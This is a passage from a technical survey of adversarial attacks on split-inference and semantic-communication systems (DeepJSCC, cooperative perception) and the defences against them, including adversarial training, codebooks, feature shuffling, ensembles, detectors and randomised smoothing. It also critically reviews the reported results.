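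The method needs only one honest car, which doesn't have to be the receiver, but it assumes that the first frame is correct. It identifies liars as the cars that never belong to a group that passes. A car could improve its record by sending honest features during some of the checks, but in the tests all the liars attacked at the same time. Small shifts would probably also go undetected. A car at 50 km/h moves 1.4 metres in 0.1 seconds, so a comparison of successive frames has to tolerate movements larger than half a metre unless it predicts them very accurately.

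The defences need different numbers of honest cars:

| Defence | Honest cars required |
|---|---|
| Median fusion | More than half of those reporting on the same place |
| ROBOSAC | The receiver, with an estimate of how many others are lying |
| *CP-uniGuard* | The receiver, with no estimate for the others |
| Occupancy check | One that sees the place, or a majority to identify the liar |
| PoseGuard | The receiver, with its own view of the object |
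| GLST | The receiver, tested with up to four attackers |
| Yu and colleagues | Any one car, with a correct first frame |

A car on the road can't easily tell whether these conditions hold, but if its own sensors are sound, it can always ignore what the other cars send. In Yu and colleagues' tests with five cars, a car that used only its own sensors had an AP of 56.35, compared with 80.73 when it cooperated with honest partners. With two cars in the group sending false features and no defence, AP fell to between 10.68 and 17.02, depending on the attack, which is far worse than using its own sensors alone. Their defence raised AP to between 68.76 and 71.87, which preserved about half or more of the benefit of cooperation.

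## Robust training and detection of altered features

A server that receives features from a single camera cannot check them against features from other senders. Its designers can still train the encoder and decoder to give correct answers from disturbed data, or add a detector that flags suspicious features. Several of these defences did well in their designers' tests, but few of those tests included an attacker who had prepared for the defence.

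### Training on attacked data

In adversarial training, the designer attacks the network while training it. For each batch of examples, an algorithm such as PGD looks for perturbations that raise the network's error. Training then adjusts the weights to lower the error on the altered examples. If H is the head, T the tail, J the error and θ all the weights, the goal is

min over θ of the average of [max over δ of J(T(H(x + δ)), y)], with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

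Zhang and colleagues, who compared DeepJSCC with classical links, call adversarial training the most robust defence in practice. It does not slow the finished network, but training with a five-step attack adds about five passes through the network for every batch.

This formula adds the perturbation to the image. To prepare for an attacker on the link, the designer would train on T(H(x) + δ) instead, and for an attacker with a radio transmitter, on T(r + δ), where r is the received signal. Training on altered images makes the head produce nearly the same features with and without the perturbation. The tail is therefore trained only on features that some image can produce, while an attacker on the link can change the features in any direction. Kumari and colleagues found this kind of weakness in the hidden layers of networks trained on attacked images.

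Tests on DeepJSCC support this reasoning. Fallahreyhani and colleagues found that training on altered images greatly improved the reconstructed images when a 20-step PGD attack changed the image before encoding. The same training gave only limited protection when an attacker's waveform changed the transmitted symbols. Their system did better by also protecting the symbols at the transmitter and cleaning the signal at the receiver. *Where to Defend?* (2026) describes a more detailed test for a system that sends text. It runs PGD on the word embeddings, on the encoder's output and on the compressed values just before transmission, so a model trained against attacks at one point can be tested against attacks at another.

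When training on altered features, the designer should set ε in proportion to the features' size. If ε were fixed, the head could lower the training error just by making all its features larger, unless a limit on transmit power or a penalty on message length discouraged this.

### Codebooks

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Semantic Communications with Masked VQ-VAE Enabled Codebook*, combined adversarial training with a codebook, a list of learned vectors that the device and the receiver share. Their device cuts a picture into 196 patches, drops half of them and computes a feature vector z for each of the rest. It then finds the nearest codebook entry,

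k = the j that minimises ‖z − eⱼ‖,

and sends only the number k. With 256 entries, each number takes 8 bits. The receiver looks up the same entry in its own copy.

The lookup can remove a small disturbance completely. Suppose that any two entries are at least a distance d apart and that the clean vector is a distance a from its entry. The device still picks the right entry if an attack moves the vector by less than

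d/2 − a.

Suppose the codebook entries are at least 10 units apart and a feature lies 2 units from its nearest entry. Any shift smaller than 3 units has no effect, but a slightly larger one can select a different entry, and the receiver then gets a vector at least 10 units from the correct one. Hu and colleagues therefore add a training penalty that pushes the entries further apart in direction.

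The lookup takes place on the device, so it helps only against changes to the picture. The link carries 8-bit entry numbers, and all 256 possible values are valid. If a man in the middle changes 00000101 to 00000100, the receiver looks up entry 4 instead of entry 5 and cannot tell from the number that it was changed. Leaving some patterns unused would catch some random errors, but an attacker with the codebook could avoid those patterns.

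Hu and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 images with five gradient steps and an l∞ budget of 0.016 (about 4/255). The table shows the remaining accuracy in per cent.

| System under attack | Attack prepared on the system itself | Prepared on a transformer | Prepared on a ResNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codebook system | 68.7 | 82.3 | 85.3 |
| Transformer | 9.5 | – | 75.3 |
| ResNet | 8.2 | 67.2 | – |

The two comparison networks were probably not adversarially trained, since they kept less than 10% accuracy. The table therefore can't show how much of the gain came from the codebook. Hu and colleagues found no obvious benefit from adversarial training against a fixed perturbation added at the receiver, though that perturbation did less harm even without it.

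A stronger attack might also reduce the 68.7%. The lookup has no useful gradient, so training copies the gradient at the decoder's input straight to the encoder's output. An attack that does the same gets only an approximate direction and has little chance to correct its mistakes in five steps. Räber and colleagues reduced a codec's accuracy to nearly zero by replacing its poor gradients with gradients from an imitation of the codec, but nobody appears to have tried this on the codebook system.

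The codebook saves bandwidth. Hu and colleagues count 196 radio symbols per picture, compared with 53,760 for JPEG. Only the JPEG count includes an error-correcting code, which doubles the length, but doubling the codebook count to 392 would still leave it below 1% of the JPEG figure. When the attack was weak (ε = 0.008), dropping more patches lowered accuracy. At ε = 0.016, accuracy was highest when the device kept half of the picture.

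### Shuffled features

*RepObE* (Lin, Xu and colleagues) combines adversarial training with a secret rearrangement of the features. The device produces four feature maps of 28 by 28 values. Using a key shared with the receiver, it reorders the rows and shifts each row sideways by an amount that grows with the row number, then does the same with the columns. The receiver reverses these steps. The shuffling moves values without mixing them, so it doesn't increase the damage from channel noise. The method can therefore be used in DeepJSCC, where ordinary encryption can't.

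The paper's security theorem consists of a count of the possible keys, about 7 × 10⁶¹, but an attacker doesn't have to guess the key. All four maps use the same arrangement, so anyone who knows the features of one message can work out where each position went by matching them with the shuffled values. An attacker with a copy of the encoder could do this after showing the camera a known picture, and could then read or alter every later message until the key changed. The shuffling also doesn't stop an attacker from resending old messages under the same key.

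The paper reports improvements of "more than 2%" and of "3% to 5%", which come from different experiments. The larger figure concerns five-step PGD attacks on CIFAR-10 pictures with ε = 0.016. TRADES, one of the methods in the comparison, penalises differences between a network's answers to clean and attacked pictures. These are the highest accuracies under attack, in per cent:

| Channel | *RepObE* | Ordinary adversarial training | TRADES |
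|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, with noise | 72.96 | 67.56 | 66.69 |
| Fading | 70.99 | 59.43 | 66.56 |

The gain over the better competitor was 5.4 points on the constant channel and 4.4 on the fading one. On MNIST with a fading channel, adversarial training raised the best accuracy under attack from 80.23% to 99.24%. It slightly lowered the best accuracy on unaltered digits, from 99.57% to 99.31%, though MNIST is an easy dataset.

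The 2% supposedly measures resistance to attackers who rebuild the picture, but the figures for that experiment are the legitimate receiver's accuracy. The only evidence about the attacker is a few example pictures that look unrecognisable. Lin and colleagues also didn't alter any features in transit, so their tests don't show whether shuffling makes tampering attacks harder.

### An ensemble that estimates the attack's strength

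A classifier trained against strong attacks usually does worse when there is no attack. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ROME*, avoid choosing one compromise by giving the receiver four classifiers. One has ordinary training, and the others train against progressively stronger radio interference. A detector examines the received signal and the four classifiers' answers, then estimates which of four levels the attack belongs to, including no attack. The final answer is

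p = w₀p₀ + w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃,

where pᵢ lists classifier i's probabilities for the possible answers and wᵢ is its weight. The detector gives the most weight to the classifier that suits the estimated level. When it is unsure between two levels, the weights divide between their classifiers.

The attacker in these tests has a radio transmitter but doesn't know the message, so it uses a neural network to generate universal perturbations from random numbers and adapt them to the available power. With a fifth of the legitimate signal's power, these perturbations reduced an undefended classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 10.00%, the same as guessing.

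Zhou and colleagues trained the classifiers and the detector on PGD, then tested the defence on a different attack, interference from the attacker's network. The detector was about as accurate as when they had trained it on that network's interference.

They also trained the attacker's network against all four classifiers and the detector together. The detector then identified the correct level 62.22% of the time on CIFAR-10 with a signal-to-noise ratio of 7 dB, and 70.91% of the time on MNIST. Random guessing would be correct 25% of the time. Confusing two neighbouring levels does little harm, but these averages don't distinguish such mistakes from attacks that the detector missed entirely. The ensemble still achieved a better balance between accuracy with and without an attack than any single classifier, though its accuracy dipped noticeably when the attack had about 13% to 40% of the signal's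 power.

PGD computed separately for each message did more damage than the attacker's network, but Zhou and colleagues show this only for the undefended classifier. They point out that a jammer couldn't prepare such an attack in time. A man in the middle, however, could delay the message while computing the change.

Their theoretical analysis is also inconclusive. They conclude that the ensemble is at least as robust as a weighted average of its classifiers, but they assume that the detector is most confident in the correct level. An adapted attacker tries to make that assumption false.

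The defence sends no extra data, but it increases the receiver's size from 1.8 million to 11.1 million parameters. It also roughly doubles the time to encode and classify an image, from 16 to 33 microseconds on a fast graphics card.

### Telling attacks from hardware faults

A faulty chip in the device can also corrupt features. The operator should repair the device if there is a fault, but distrust the camera's input if there is an attack. Esposito, Magliano and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Detection and Classification of Adversarial and Fault-Induced Threats in Split Computing*, present a small neural network that tries to distinguish the two. It runs on the server beside the tail and labels each incoming set of features as clean, attacked or faulty.

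The researchers used 2,500 ImageNet photographs and a split ResNet-50 with bottlenecks of six widths. To imitate faults, they flipped bits in the head's calculations in patterns typical of graphics processors. After balancing the three classes, they had 6,000 samples for training, 750 for choosing settings and 750 for the final test.

The F1 score combines precision, the share of a detector's alarms that are correct, with recall, the share of real cases it finds:

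F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The extra computation in the table is relative to split inference without the detector. All figures are percentages.

| Channels sent | Clean features labelled attacked | Attacked features labelled clean | F1 | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.66 | 13.06 | 90.04 | 26.59 |
| 2 | 6.43 | 2.86 | 96.66 | 26.74 |
| 3 | 4.42 | 2.01 | 97.84 | 31.07 |
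| 6 | 5.22 | 6.53 | 96.09 | 33.33 |
| 9 | 0.40 | 4.02 | 98.51 | 34.32 |
| 12 | 0.80 | 4.02 | 98.65 | 34.52 |

Esposito and colleagues recommend 3 channels as the best balance between detection and computation. Their published error rates for 3 channels imply an F1 of about 96.8%, not the reported 97.84%. The results for 12 channels also contain a mistake, because the percentages for the three possible labels of attacked features add up to only 91%.

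An older attack detector, which measures how far features are from typical ones, scored 84.58% with 3 channels and required 178% more computation. A fault detector that needs very little computation scored exactly 66.67% at three of the six widths. When half the samples are faulty, a detector that flags every sample gets this score, so this one probably could not tell faulty samples from normal ones at those widths.

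#### False alarms on live video

At 30 frames a second, the server checks 1,800 messages a minute, so a false-alarm rate of 1% would cause 18 false alarms a minute. With 3 channels, the detector labelled 4.42% of clean features as attacked, which would cause about 80 a minute. The 4.42% figure appears to come from 11 errors in 249 clean samples, so the true rate could plausibly be between 2% and 8%.

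If an attacker altered one frame in 10,000, only about one alarm in 450 would be real, even if the detector caught nearly every attack. The server could wait for three alarms in a row, which would reduce false alarms to about one every six minutes if errors in successive frames were independent. The errors probably aren't independent, because successive frames look alike. Without waiting for three alarms, sending 9 channels would lower the false alarm rate to about 7 a minute with only slightly more computation, but it would triple the number of values to send.

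#### The attack it learned to detect

Esposito and colleagues trained and tested the detector on one type of attack. The attacker knows the head, can query the tail and changes only the picture. The study assumes nobody tampers with the link. Each step of the attack changes the picture in the direction that increases the size of the features, ‖H(x)‖. The attack stops when the tail's output changes or after at most 300 steps.

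An attack that enlarges features is likely to leave traces. With 3 channels, the largest value was 7.94 in attacked features and 6.96 in clean ones. Esposito and colleagues attribute some missed attacks to perturbations that make features look as clean as possible, but their published algorithm contains no step that does this. An attacker who knew about the detector could add such a step. The study didn't test this, and it tested only one type of attack.

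The data preparation may also have made the task easier. Each photograph could appear in clean, attacked and faulty versions, and the paper doesn't report whether versions of the same photograph were kept from appearing in both the training and test sets. It also describes preprocessing the three classes separately. If that included rescaling the features, the rescaling could have helped reveal the class. A live server couldn't rescale features this way because it doesn't know their class in advance.

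### Guarantees from added noise

Randomised smoothing offers a mathematical guarantee instead of a result against particular attacks. The receiver runs a classifier on many copies of the input, each with fresh Gaussian noise, and takes the most common answer. If the correct answer has a probability p above one half, no perturbation with an l2 size below

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can change the result. Here σ is the standard deviation of the added noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) guaranteed 49% accuracy on ImageNet against changes with an l2 size below 127/255, or about 0.5.

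Smoothing also works on features. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) adds noise to an encoder's output and proves that the answer stays the same if the encoded text changes by no more than R. *SPLITZ* (2024) smooths the second half of an image classifier and trains the first half to magnify changes as little as possible. If the second half tolerates changes of up to R and the first half magnifies changes by at most a factor of L, the guarantee covers changes to the image of up to R/L. On CIFAR-10, *SPLITZ* guaranteed 43.2% accuracy for image changes of up to 1.0, compared with at most 22.0% for ordinary smoothing.

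Nobody appears to have tested smoothing on features sent over a link. Its guarantee would suit radio attacks, because a limit on the attacker's power also limits the l2 norm of the perturbation. In Sagduyu and colleagues' system with 40 symbols, an attacker as strong as the channel noise could add a perturbation with an l2 norm of 6.3 times the noise's standard deviation. If the receiver added equally strong noise and reached p = 0.99, the guarantee would cover only 2.33 standard deviations, which corresponds to an attacker with about 14% of the noise's power. Adding more noise could extend the guarantee but would also make the classifier less accurate.

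Certifying every message would take a lot of computation. To establish with 99.9% confidence that p is at least 0.99, the tail has to give the same answer for at least 688 noisy copies. At 30 frames a second, that is over 20,000 runs of the tail each second. The guarantee also does little against a man in the middle, who can make a larger change than it covers.

### What a convincing test needs

Zhang and colleagues' survey of AI defences identifies critical gaps in the metrics, benchmarks and experimental settings for semantic communication. Carlini and colleagues' rules for image classifiers are a starting point, but a system that sends features needs additional checks.

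The attack has to happen where the defence is meant to work. A test on altered pictures is weak evidence about altered features, as Fallahreyhani and colleagues' results show. The attacker should also know the defence and optimise against all of it. For a tail with a detector D, where a higher D means more suspicion, the attacker should look for a δ that maximises

J(T(z + δ), y) − λD(z + δ),

and try many values of λ. The first term makes the answer wrong, and the second keeps the features from looking suspicious. The attack also has to overcome any gradient masking from rounding, a codebook lookup or random noise.

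The tester should keep adding steps and random restarts until they stop improving the attack, and check that a large enough perturbation reduces accuracy to zero. The tester should try the detector on types of attack that it didn't train on, and on genuine features from another picture. The detector should also run on hours of ordinary video with dim light, blur and lost packets, so that the operator knows how many false alarms to expect. The comparison system should have the same bit rate and the same training apart from the defence.

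None of these defences has passed a test that meets all these conditions. *ROME* comes closest.

| Defence | Where the tested attacks acted | Attack unlike those in training | Attacker adapted to the defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codebook, Hu and colleagues | Picture and received signal | Perturbations prepared on other networks | Five steps on the picture |
| Shuffling, Lin and colleagues | Picture | No | Five steps on the picture, none against the shuffling |
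| Ensemble, Zhou and colleagues | Received signal | Yes | Yes, but without knowing the message |
| Fault and attack detector, Esposito and colleagues | Picture | No | No |

Smoothing isn't in the table because its guarantee covers every attack within the radius, so testing its accuracy and speed on a real link is more useful than testing it against attackers. For *ROME*, the most useful next experiment would be to run PGD against the whole ensemble with an attacker who knows each message. This would show how much of the measured robustness depends on the attacker not knowing the messages.
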